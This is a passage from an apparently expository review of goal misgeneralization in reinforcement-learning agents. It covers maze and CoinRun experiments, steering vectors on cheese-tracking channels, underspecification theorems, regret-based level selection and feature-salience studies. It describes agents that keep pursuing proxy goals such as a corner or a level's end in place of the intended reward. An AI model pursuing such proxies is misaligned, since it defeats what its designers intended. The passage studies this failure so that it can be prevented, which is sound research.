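| 11 randomly selected channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

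The position of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and not for the random ones, as expected. But the changes are small, and replacing the cheese-tracking channels changes the mouse's behaviour more than replacing random channels does, even when the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest that they may have selected channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. The average also hides where the changes occur, and a large change at one junction matters more than many tiny ones along a corridor. This last point is reasonable, since the earlier test looked at junctions and found a much clearer difference, but that test had no control with random channels.

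### Redirecting the mouse with one number

In one experiment, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at a point corresponding to a square of the maze, and let the network run as normal. The mouse often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and tried to send the mouse to each square in turn. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path. For a path of *t* moves with probabilities p₁ to p_t, it is

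(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores are not success rates, because they count only the direct path, and a mouse that hesitated and still arrived would not get full credit. Small differences in the score can mean large differences in what the mouse does. A ten-move path has a probability of about 1.3% with a score of 0.647 and about 2.6% with a score of 0.695.

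The edits worked less well the further the target was from the path between the mouse's start and the top-right corner. Copying the channels also had limits. When Mini and colleagues copied them from a maze with cheese in the bottom-right corner, the mouse in most cases went towards the top right instead. The researchers had put the cheese signal directly into the channels, so a failure to see distant cheese can't fully explain why the mouse didn't follow it. At least part of the failure must arise later in the network, or in the competition with whatever draws the mouse to the top-right corner.

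Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these edits, so Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for pursuing cheese besides the 11 channels.

### Vectors that work in one direction

Mini and colleagues also changed all 32,768 activations at once. For each maze, they recorded the activations with and without cheese while the mouse was at its starting square. They called the difference the *cheese vector* and subtracted it from the activations on every later move.

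Subtracting the difference at the starting square is uninteresting because it simply gives the activations for a maze without cheese. The subtraction also worked after the mouse had moved, which wasn't guaranteed. Across 100 mazes, it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect.

Subtracting the vector is better explained as hiding the cheese from the network than as weakening the mouse's attraction to it. After the subtraction, the mouse often behaved just as it did when the cheese was absent, though not in every maze. Adding the vector does nothing, presumably because the network already detects the cheese, but it should have strengthened the attraction if the vector represented how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese. In the examples examined, a cheese vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese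 was within about two squares of its original position. An edit that reduced the mouse's interest in cheese generally would not depend on where the cheese was.

The *top-right vector* had the opposite asymmetry. Mini and colleagues obtained it by comparing a maze with a version altered so that the mouse could reach a point higher up in the top right. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. The researchers suggest that the network represents how much priority to give the corner, and that the vector raises this priority. But then subtracting the vector should presumably have lowered it. The vector may instead make the network act as if there were an open path further into the corner, which would be a change in perception, as with the cheese vector.

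The researchers also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and in the example they show, each still had its usual effect. This suggests that the network handles cheese and corner at least partly separately. But they found no set of channels for the corner comparable to the 11 for the cheese. The evidence for an internal target is therefore much better for the cheese, which the designers intended the mouse to pursue, than for the corner, which is supposed to be its proxy goal. The attraction to the corner may have no compact representation and could instead be a tendency spread across many weights, as one might expect of a heuristic.

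### Several goals or several heuristics

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one. It could equally have several heuristics, such as "approach cheese if it is close or near the top right" and "otherwise follow the path towards the top right". Under both descriptions, the mouse can competently go to either destination and its choice depends on distance, so the 82.4% accuracy is not evidence for one over the other.

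The single-activation edit is the best evidence for a goal. Changing one activation can make the mouse find its way to places where there was never any cheese in training. This suggests that the network has some general ability to find routes and that the cheese channels give it a destination. Separate habits, each tied to a familiar scene, would be unlikely to produce this behavior.

One objection to calling this a goal is that channel 55 may only represent where the cheese is. In that case, the edit changed something more like a belief, just as a person misled about where the cheese is will go to the wrong place while still wanting the same thing. The distinction may not matter much in a network this simple, since a signal that marks a location and makes the mouse go there functions partly as a belief and partly as a goal. The edit does show that the destination is partly separable from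 the means of getting there. That is more than a direction rule would need, but less than a goal that the mouse pursues wherever the target is.

The heuristic description better explains why cheese loses its influence on the agent when it is far from where training put it, even if the researchers supply the cheese signal artificially. If visual closeness matters as well as path length, that also suggests the agent reacts to how the maze looks rather than calculating what each route would bring. Researchers have no comparable way to control the destination in the case of the corner, so the evidence supports at most a place rule that takes account of the walls.

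It is tempting to think that goals would make an agent's choices orderly and heuristics would make them haphazard. Brown and Young tested how orderly the choices of such agents are. They placed each of their maze agents in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects and running 100 episodes for each pair. They then tried to summarize each agent's preferences by giving every object a single score, so that

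p(A before B) = σ(score(A) − score(B))

The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents had trained with one rewarded object at a time, and nothing in that training made their choices between objects in unfamiliar pairs consistent.

This result makes it less plausible that these agents act on a set of unrelated reflexes, but it doesn't favour goals over orderly heuristics. An agent drawn to certain colours and shapes, each with a fixed strength, could produce the same scores. Mini and colleagues' formula for the mouse has the same form, with distances in place of the objects' scores, so it too can describe either two goals of varying importance or two attractions of varying strength. Brown and Young compared only objects, so their result may not extend to a choice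 between an object and a place.

To go further, researchers would have to trace how the later layers combine the cheese signal with the walls to produce a move. Researchers have attempted this for other agents. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives a mechanistic description of planning in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues investigate whether an agent without an explicit model of its world can learn to plan, which they define as choosing actions by predicting and evaluating their long-run consequences. Both networks are recurrent, so they can carry intermediate results forward and keep working on them. The Maze network has no memory, so if it plans a route, it has to work out the whole route again from each new frame.

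## Training levels that do not tell the coin from its place

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels in which the obstacles varied widely but the coin was always at the end. Another 100,000 such levels would not have helped, because running to the end would still have earned as much reward as pursuing the coin.

*Underspecification* occurs when policies that behave differently elsewhere score equally well on the training levels. It is a property of the levels and the reward, so it exists before any agent is trained on them.

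Shah and colleagues give an example with no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for Alice by searching for weights on three features: the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night. Alice cares most about flying non-stop, but she also prefers cheap flights and daytime flights. In both of the past bookings the assistant sees, she took a non-stop night flight that cost more than at least one of the alternatives. Weights of −1 for price, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights fit these choices, but so do +1, −5 and +2. An assistant whose search works correctly could still settle on the second set, and would then book Alice expensive night flights.

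Underspecification can occur even when the reward is correct. CoinRun correctly rewarded the agent for getting the coin rather than for reaching the end of the level. But the coin was always at the end of the training levels, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the idea precisely for each level. V(π; θ) is the average discounted reward that policy π earns in level θ under the intended objective, and Ṽ(π; θ) is what the same policy would earn if the proxy goal were the reward.

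- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that maximizes Ṽ also maximizes V.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that maximizes Ṽ falls more than C short of the highest possible V.

If C is 0, every level is one or the other. The definitions are deliberately asymmetric. They concern only whether pursuing the proxy can reduce intended reward, because that reduction would let training discourage it.

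Suppose the cheese is in the middle of a maze and walls close off the corner completely. No policy can earn any proxy reward, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese. Because the definition requires only "at least one" such policy, the level counts as distinguishing, even though a particular mouse that likes corners might lose nothing in it. For this reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such levels "possibly" distinguishing.

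Whether a level can distinguish the intended goal from a proxy also depends on the proxy. Ordinary CoinRun levels don't separate getting the coin from reaching the end, but they easily separate getting the coin from jumping as often as possible. Calling a set of levels underspecified therefore isn't very informative without naming the goals they fail to separate.

### When the wrong policy is good enough

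Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume it may return any policy whose average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment, with all other levels non-distinguishing. They prove in their first theorem that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is the best possible for the proxy goal in deployment and falls more than βC short on the intended objective.

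For example, suppose that reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1 and missing it earns 0, with no discounting. Of 1,000 training levels, 990 have the cheese in the corner and 10 have it elsewhere. A perfect mouse averages 1, and a mouse that always goes to the corner and never meets the cheese by accident averages 0.99. If any average within 0.02 of the best is good enough in training, both mice qualify. If they are then deployed in 1,000 levels, 900 of which have the cheese elsewhere, the perfect mouse still averages 1 but the corner mouse averages 0.1.

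The general proof follows the same steps. A policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

In the original CoinRun and Maze experiments, α was 0, so the tolerance is irrelevant. The theorem also covers training sets with a few moved coins. In those, ignoring the coin loses the agent some reward, but perhaps too little to matter.

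Goal misgeneralization is possible when the share of training levels with moved cheese is ε or less, but a larger share does not rule it out. With 50 moved cheeses in 1,000 levels, a mouse that missed them all would average 0.95 and fall outside the tolerance. A mouse that headed for the corner but happened to run into 35 of the 50 would average 0.985 and stay inside it.

### Choosing levels by regret

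One remedy is to stop averaging over a fixed mix of levels. *Regret* is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best that any policy could earn in a level:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′

The corner mouse's average regret in training was 0.01, but its regret was 1 in each level where it missed the cheese. Training for *minimax expected regret* looks for the policy that has the lowest expected regret on whichever mix of levels is worst for it. In effect, an opponent picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. For a corner mouse, these would all be levels with the cheese outside the corner.

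Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their second theorem that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum also earns within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. A perfect mouse has no regret in any level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has regret of at most ε on any mix.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker version for agents that see only part of it, as in CoinRun, where the coin is not always in view. The opponent also needs access to levels where the cheese has been moved, and the reward has to be correct in those levels.

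An opponent that looked for low reward instead of high regret would be less useful, because it would choose mazes where walls enclose the cheese and no policy can earn anything. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, such mazes made up about 80% of the opponent's collection in most runs, compared with about 18% of the ordinary training levels. The agents trained this way failed even in ordinary mazes.

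The second theorem holds for any inductive bias, provided that training finds such a policy. A learner's preference for places over objects can determine the outcome only when the choice of levels and the tolerance allow more than one outcome.

### Mazes with a few moved cheeses

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-world games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. Each level is a 13 by 13 grid with walls on about a quarter of its squares. The agent receives a set of yes-or-no maps showing where things are, instead of a picture.

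In the first game, the cheese is normally in the top-left corner. In the second, it is normally on a dish, and the episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. Normal levels of this game have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects keys for their own sake wastes time there.

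The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and tried 0% and 100%. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in the game with keys, and tested them on 256 levels that were nearly all distinguishing.

| Game | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
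| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

When distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of training, the agents still did well in normal levels, and in distinguishing levels they did well at the proxy goal. They had kept their skills, so their low reward in distinguishing levels was a case of goal misgeneralization.

Regret-based training needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner game, every version succeeded when only 1% of the training levels were distinguishing. The most advanced version, which could make altered copies of levels and had access to the best possible score in each, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero. Versions with less information were less reliable. In the game with keys, one of them did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible score from the highest score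 so far, and high scores were hard to get in levels with few chests.

When no training levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, regret-based training also failed, unless the changes it made to levels could move the cheese or alter the numbers of keys and chests. Without such changes, the opponent that picks training levels had no way to find or make one that distinguished the two goals.

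Longer training helped a little. In the game with the dish, when 0.1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels, agents trained the ordinary way gradually stopped seeking the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since more training should mean a smaller tolerance. With even smaller shares of distinguishing levels, ordinary training still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did within 200 million.

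### Moving some of the coins

CoinRun needed less correction than the corner game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin randomly placed in different shares of the training levels, and again compared them with a policy that couldn't see the coin. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization in the test levels, and moving it more often reduced misgeneralization further.

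Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a cruder baseline in *CoinRun*, a policy that picks at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right. This policy collected 55.50% of the moved coins. An agent trained as in Langosco and colleagues' work, with the coin always at the end, collected 59.13% in 50,000 test levels. A gap of 3.63 percentage points over so many levels is very unlikely to be chance. But it needn't mean that the agent noticed the coins, because the random policy often dies early and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Shah and colleagues' control avoids this problem because they tested the same agent with the coin hidden, so its skill with obstacles was the same in both conditions.

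Armstrong and colleagues also looked at individual levels. In one, their standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was clearly visible behind the agent.

If 2% of training levels have moved coins and an agent that ignores coins still touches 59% of those, it misses the coin in only about 0.8% of all training levels. This figure is approximate because the percentages come from different research groups. Still, a loss of under 1% of the available reward was apparently enough to turn most of the agents' misses into catches. In the corner game, a mouse that ignored the cheese in a training mix with 1% moved cheeses would have lost a similar share, at most about 1%, but ordinary training did not correct this behavior.

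So the share of reward at stake does not by itself predict when an agent will switch from pursuing the place to pursuing the object. The games also differ in what the agent sees and in how hard the object is to learn about, and either difference could change the share at which the agent switches.

### Coins near the end and cheese near the corner

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from its usual place at the end of the level. In one set of runs, they placed it either at the end or 10% or 20% of the level's length before the end, so it was away from the end in about two thirds of the training levels. The resulting agents collected coins anywhere in the level.

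The same approach worked much less well in Maze. Langosco and colleagues took their series of Maze networks, trained with cheese in regions from 1 to 16 squares across, and tested them with cheese anywhere in the maze. Performance improved as the training region grew, but the agents kept using location until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because "go to the corner" had by then become an imperfect guide to reward.

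The result seems hard to explain by underspecification. With a 5 by 5 region, the cheese is on the corner square in only a minority of levels, so a mouse that went to that square and waited would usually earn nothing. Most training levels therefore separated the cheese from the corner, yet the agent still relied on location.

But the levels in the sweep separated the cheese from only one proxy, which was going to the corner and waiting there. A mouse that heads for the top-right region and then takes any cheese nearby would find the cheese in nearly every training level. Even if it went all the way to the corner first and then had to go back ten squares to the right turning, it would take only 20 extra steps and lose about 2% of the reward. It would lose less if it turned off as soon as the cheese was close. The levels therefore barely distinguish this two-part policy from seeking the cheese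 itself, however often they penalize waiting in the corner.

The sweep therefore shows that some training levels did distinguish pursuing the cheese from going to the corner, but training may still not have distinguished pursuing cheese throughout the maze from pursuing it in only one part.

The two-part policy, "travel to the usual place and take the reward if you meet it", may also explain why a modest spread of positions was enough in CoinRun. A CoinRun level is a kind of corridor, so an agent that runs right comes near almost every coin, and the policy succeeds in most altered levels. It fails in many altered mazes because a mouse on its way to the corner comes near only the cheese close to its route.

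If so, Shah and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of coin-seeking than it seems. Their agents clearly learned to respond to coins, but scores on coins scattered along the way do not show whether the agents would turn round for a coin they had already passed.

How often the object moves matters as well as how far. In a variant of the corner game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the cheese in the corner in some training levels and placed it within a surrounding region in the rest. Ordinary training gave poor results for every size of region. Regret-based training did better in some cases, because it could select the levels with moved cheese more often. Langosco and colleagues' sweep instead placed the cheese within the enlarged region in every training level.

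The Maze network trained on the 5 by 5 region, however, usually reached cheese outside that region in the mazes that Mini and colleagues selected. A mouse that responded only to nearby cheese would not have done so. The training levels required neither this wider pursuit of cheese nor its limits. Underspecified levels allow a learner to generalize better than it had to, as well as worse.

### Using levels without rewards

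If the training levels fit two goals, an agent might identify both and find out later which one its designers meant. Shah and colleagues suggest a similar general safeguard, in which the system keeps every function that fits the training data and defers to a person where the functions disagree.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a version of it in CoinRun, using ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, where the lead researchers work. Their agent first learned in ordinary levels which situations brought reward. It then explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. It mostly went right, received no reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each level. ACE compared these recordings with what the agent had learned in the ordinary levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one high at the right-hand end of the level and the other high at the coin.

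A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidate reward functions and collected 65.42% of the moved coins. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the one that showed the correct reward. This agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen function and collected 71.70% of the moved coins. In the level where the standard agent had jumped at the wall, the second agent went back for the coin.

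Armstrong and colleagues emphasize that the agent received no new reward information in the altered levels. That is true of the prudent agent, but a person's choice between two images is information about the reward, even if it is only one bit. The altered levels showed that the coin can be somewhere other than the end of the level, but not which of the two the designers were rewarding, so someone had to supply that information from outside.

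The experiment supports the underspecification account fairly directly, because one algorithm recovered both goals from the same rewarded levels. It is weaker evidence for the method itself. The algorithm is proprietary, so other groups cannot easily check it, and the researchers tried it in only one game. They also give no score for an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins. Some coins may be very difficult to reach, so it is hard to judge how far 71.70% is from the best possible result.

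### Why some solutions win

Underspecification does not determine which of the tied policies a learner will reach. Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but diverge from it later. They call these conditions necessary but not sufficient, and say the rest depends on inductive bias.

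In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' game, the cheese and the dish play symmetrical parts, except that the agent sees the dish's position on six of its maps and the cheese's on only one. When the researchers reduced the six maps to one, ordinary training became fairly robust, even with very few levels that distinguished the cheese from the dish. Adding maps back made training much more likely to produce an agent that sought the dish. The mazes and rewards were the same throughout, so only the way the dish appeared to the agent can account for the difference.

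Underspecification is also a limited explanation because any training set that leaves out part of what the agent will meet later is compatible with some bad policy. For example, a policy could pursue coins in the kinds of level that occurred in training and run left in all others. It would earn full reward in training, but nobody expects a network to learn it. If the existence of such a policy were enough to explain a failure, it would explain every failure in new levels equally well and leave the successes unexplained.

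The idea is testable when it specifies two goals and a measurable loss. It then predicts that an agent should stop pursuing the proxy if training includes enough levels in which pursuing it reduces reward. The prediction held in CoinRun and in all three grid-world games. The number of levels needed depended on the learner and the game, and explaining this requires asking why location is easier to learn than the object.

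### Whether "misgeneralization" is the right word

If the training levels never favoured the coin over the end of the level, it may seem unfair to say that the agent generalized wrongly, since the evidence supported both goals equally. On this view, the designers made the mistake by choosing levels that didn't show which goal they wanted.

The designers chose those levels, but calling the behavior "misgeneralization" does not have to imply blame. The reward function was the same throughout training, and it also covers levels the agent never saw. It gives 10 for a coin in the middle of a level and nothing for reaching an empty right-hand end. The agent's policy therefore earns little on such levels, whether or not the agent had any way to learn this.

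People talk about other learners in the same way. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf appeared with snow. The classifier then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. That label is still wrong for a husky, even though snow was a perfect guide in training.

The reply works less well when the reward function doesn't cover the new situation. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually chose the gem. Training had not settled which of the two should count as the target. Langosco and colleagues say this is goal misgeneralization if the designers meant the agent to collect lines, so in this case the term does depend on what the designers intended.

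In other cases the training data did contain the relevant information. The agent that collected too many shields in Shah and colleagues' experiment had been rewarded during training for collecting apples, but never for picking up a shield. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps instead of 25 experienced stretches without monsters and did not collect too many shields. In the grid-world corner game where the cheese was moved in 1% of levels, the agent had also trained on many levels in which going to the corner earned nothing. "Misgeneralization" is a fair description of what these agents did, because their training had given them some reason to act differently.

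## Why the location is learned rather than the object

In ordinary CoinRun levels, running right earns as much reward as going to the coin, so which one an agent learns must depend on how easily its network learns to use each feature. Most of the evidence on this comes from image classifiers, and some from maze agents that had to choose between a familiar colour and a familiar shape.

### What makes a feature easy to use

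Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right answer, and its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial data sets that let them set each property independently. When two features were equally predictive, each giving the right answer 90% of the time, the networks relied on the more available one. If the gap in availability was large enough, the networks relied on the more available feature even when it was less predictive.

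The next experiment tested this with pictures that each contained a circle and a square in random places. The colour of each shape indicated the picture's class. A standard image classifier leaned towards whichever shape was larger, even when its colour predicted the class less reliably.

The tall wall at the end of a CoinRun level fills much more of the picture than the coin beside it, so the wall should be easier for a network to learn to use. Consistent with this, Langosco and colleagues found that their critic gave high values near the wall whether or not a coin was there. The parallel with classifiers is only suggestive, because classifiers learn from a labelled answer for every picture, while CoinRun agents learn from a single delayed reward.

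The tendency depends on the model as well as the data. Hermann and colleagues found little of it in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs. One hidden layer was enough to produce it, and extra layers made it stronger.

Researchers often use *shortcut* to mean an easy but unintended feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no unified formal definition of the term, and defines a shortcut by comparing two features. In CoinRun, location is a shortcut only relative to the coin, and only because the designers wanted agents to pursue the coin.

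Moving right is even easier to learn than approaching the wall. An agent can do it without using the picture, by making "right" more probable in every situation. To go to the coin, the agent has to detect it, work out which side it is on, and move that way. In ordinary levels the coin is never behind the agent, so the agent gets no practice at turning back for it during training.

Moving right is also useful in nearly every frame, whereas the coin comes into view only towards the end of the level. This makes moving right a simpler and denser objective than the intended one of reaching the coin, as Langosco and colleagues expect of proxies.

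Agents probably also learn the location before the object. The policy that Cobbe and colleagues trained on blanked-out images collected about half the coins, so an agent can earn a good deal of reward before it has learned to use the images. This order is inferred from scores rather than observed directly.

### How one feature crowds out another

An agent that first learned to move right could still learn about coins later. *Gradient starvation* is one reason why it might not.

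A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, and the *gradient* gives the size and direction of each adjustment. Once the network gets an example right using one feature, the error on that example is small, so its gradient is also small and the network learns little about the example's other features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

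Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let zⱼ* be the trained network's response to feature *j*, and let sᵢ be the strength of feature *i* in the training data. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Making one feature stronger makes the network respond less to the other. They proved this for a simplified network that sorts examples into two classes, provided that the two features differ in strength and learning about one affects learning about the other.

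They also trained a small network to separate two groups of points on a plane. At first it needed both the horizontal and the vertical position of each point, and it learned a curved boundary. The researchers then moved the groups slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now relied only on horizontal position. Neither longer training nor several standard methods for preventing overfitting changed this.

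Reinforcement learning has no labelled answers, but something similar should happen there. In the basic policy-gradient update, on which PPO builds, the push towards an action is proportional to

A × (1 − π)

where π is the probability that the agent already gives the action and A is how much better things went than the critic estimated. Suppose an agent approaching the end of the level already moves right with probability 0.99. The second factor is then only 0.01. If the critic has learned to expect reward near the wall, A is close to zero as well. The agent therefore has almost no incentive to connect its move with the coin in the picture.

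Starvation explains why a dominant feature stays dominant, but not which feature becomes dominant. Pezeshki and colleagues note that ignoring the weaker features can also prevent overfitting, if the dominant one still predicts well in new situations.

### How a convolutional network registers position

A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, so it might detect what is in the image but not where it is. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) tested this on networks trained to recognize objects. They froze each network and trained a small add-on to predict, from the network's activations, how far to the left or right each point lay.

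With one of the networks, the add-on's answers correlated with the true positions at 0.93 on ordinary photographs and 0.99 on plain black images, which contain nothing to recognize. When the add-on worked directly from the photographs, without the network, the correlation was 0.01.

The main source of this position information is *zero padding*, a border of zeros that lets the filters work at the image's edges. Filters respond differently near the border, and later layers can spread that difference inwards. Islam, Kowal and colleagues found in *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) that networks without padding do not encode position.

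The network that Langosco and colleagues used makes position even easier to exploit. After the last convolutional layer, it *flattens* the result into one long list, and each entry has its own weights in the next layer. The same pattern is therefore a separate input when it appears in the top right of the picture than when it appears in the bottom left. Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Impoola* that the layer after flattening contains about 84% of the standard network's weights.

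Researchers replaced the flattening with an average of each channel over the whole picture. In a test on one Procgen game, shifting the characters within the picture changed the new agent's choices much less than the original agent's. Scores on new levels also rose across the suite, most in games where the view does not follow the agent.

Maze is one of those games. Its picture shows a fixed map, so in mazes of the same size the top-right corner is always in the same part of the picture, and the flattened layer can pick it out directly. In CoinRun the view moves with the agent, so no fixed part of the picture corresponds to the end of the level. The agent has to see the wall or just keep going right. Position encoding may therefore help explain why the mouse goes to the corner, but it is a poor explanation for running right in CoinRun, where the easiest rule doesn't use position.

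If that is correct, averaging might make Maze agents less attached to the corner, but Trumpp and colleagues measured scores on ordinary levels and did not move the cheese. Averaging would not remove position information completely. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows that different channels can carry it through the averaging step.

### Colour against shape

In Langosco and colleagues' line-and-gem test, both objects were in random places, so location played no part. The agent, trained on a yellow line, chose the yellow gem over the red line 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Colour seems easier to learn than shape.

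Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this test. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. The objects that remained were one to four coloured pixels, so they had very little visible shape. In many levels, the agent may have chosen the gem because the line was missing from its picture.

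The researchers built a simpler version, with 5 by 5 mazes, pure colours and shapes that remained visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each set of runs, only the random seed varied, which changed the network's initial weights and its training levels. Most of the first 100 agents again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they made the line green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

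This makes sense because the agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid. If it uses green, it will respond to a green line but not to a red one.

To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and gave the agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred green to red also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. The researchers conclude that much of the apparent preference for colour over shape comes from an arbitrary choice of colour channel, which can change with the random seed.

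That leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it ranked objects by shape first and colour second. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel shows the line, and expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. Both objects are equally bright in the red channel, so the channel account doesn't predict which one an agent will prefer. An agent with a clear preference must have used shape, or reacted to the green in the yellow line.

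Brown and Young found nearly the reverse, with shape usually outweighing colour. From their agents' choices they estimated how strongly each feature drives what an agent goes on to pursue. These are the estimates for the features that appeared in training goals:

| Feature | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
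| Black | 1.6 |

Even here, agents do not always prefer shape to color. An agent trained on a red cross later preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Black is probably a weak cue because the maze walls are also black.

Object size is one obvious reason why these results differ from Langosco and colleagues', but it cannot be the only one. Each square in Brown and Young's mazes measured 16 by 16 pixels in the agent's picture, enough to tell a cross from a ring, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's shapes were visible too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's main test used yellow, which shares a channel with both red and green, while Brown and Young used red and blue, which share none. Brown and Young also used a network with three convolutional layers instead of fifteen, and averaged preferences over many pairs of objects instead of relying on one.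 Because all of this differed at once, it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

*Feature salience* (how readily a learner picks up a feature) therefore depends on how the particular game draws the feature and how the network processes it. None of these experiments shows that agents generally prefer colours to shapes or places to objects.

### Sharing value among features

Brown and Young went on to model how training divides value among the features of a goal. They call their method *latent policy gradients* and fitted it to 298 agents. It describes each object by a list φ, with a 1 for every feature the object has and a 0 for every other. The object's value is

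v = φ · Sw

Here **w** is a list of ten numbers that change during training, and S is a fixed table of saliences. If only one object is present, the model agent pursues it with probability σ(v), where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for the mouse's choices. Training on a goal changes **w** so as to increase

J = σ(v) + τh(σ(v))

The first part is the probability of reaching the goal. The second part, in which h is the entropy, rewards the model for leaving some uncertainty in the agent's behaviour, and τ sets how much this counts. Each training step then changes **w** in proportion to

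(1 − τv) σ(v) (1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

The first factor shrinks to zero as v approaches 1/τ, so 1/τ acts as a target value. All the goal's features contribute to the total, and learning stops when that total reaches the target.

The model has 57 fitted parameters. Excluding near-ties, it correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 87.7% of cases. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained on a single goal, it predicted the choices of agents trained on two goals in sequence with about half the error of uniform guessing.

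Brown and Young note how closely this resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of animal conditioning. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that an animal learns from the difference between the reward it receives and the reward that all the cues present lead it to expect:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the strength of the animal's association between cue *i* and the reward, and αᵢ is the cue's salience. The learning rate β depends on the reward, λ is the maximum total strength the reward can support, and ΣV is the summed strength of all the cues present.

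To compare the two rules, suppose that training on one feature has no direct effect on the value of any other. S then has only its diagonal entries sᵢ, and feature *i* contributes Vᵢ = sᵢwᵢ to the object's value. For small steps, Brown and Young's rule becomes

ΔVᵢ ∝ sᵢ²(1/τ − v)

The target 1/τ replaces λ from the Rescorla-Wagner model, and v is the sum of the contributions. The factor omitted here affects how fast learning goes but not how the features divide it. Unlike in the Rescorla-Wagner model, salience is squared, and Vᵢ measures a tendency to pursue an object rather than an expectation of reward.

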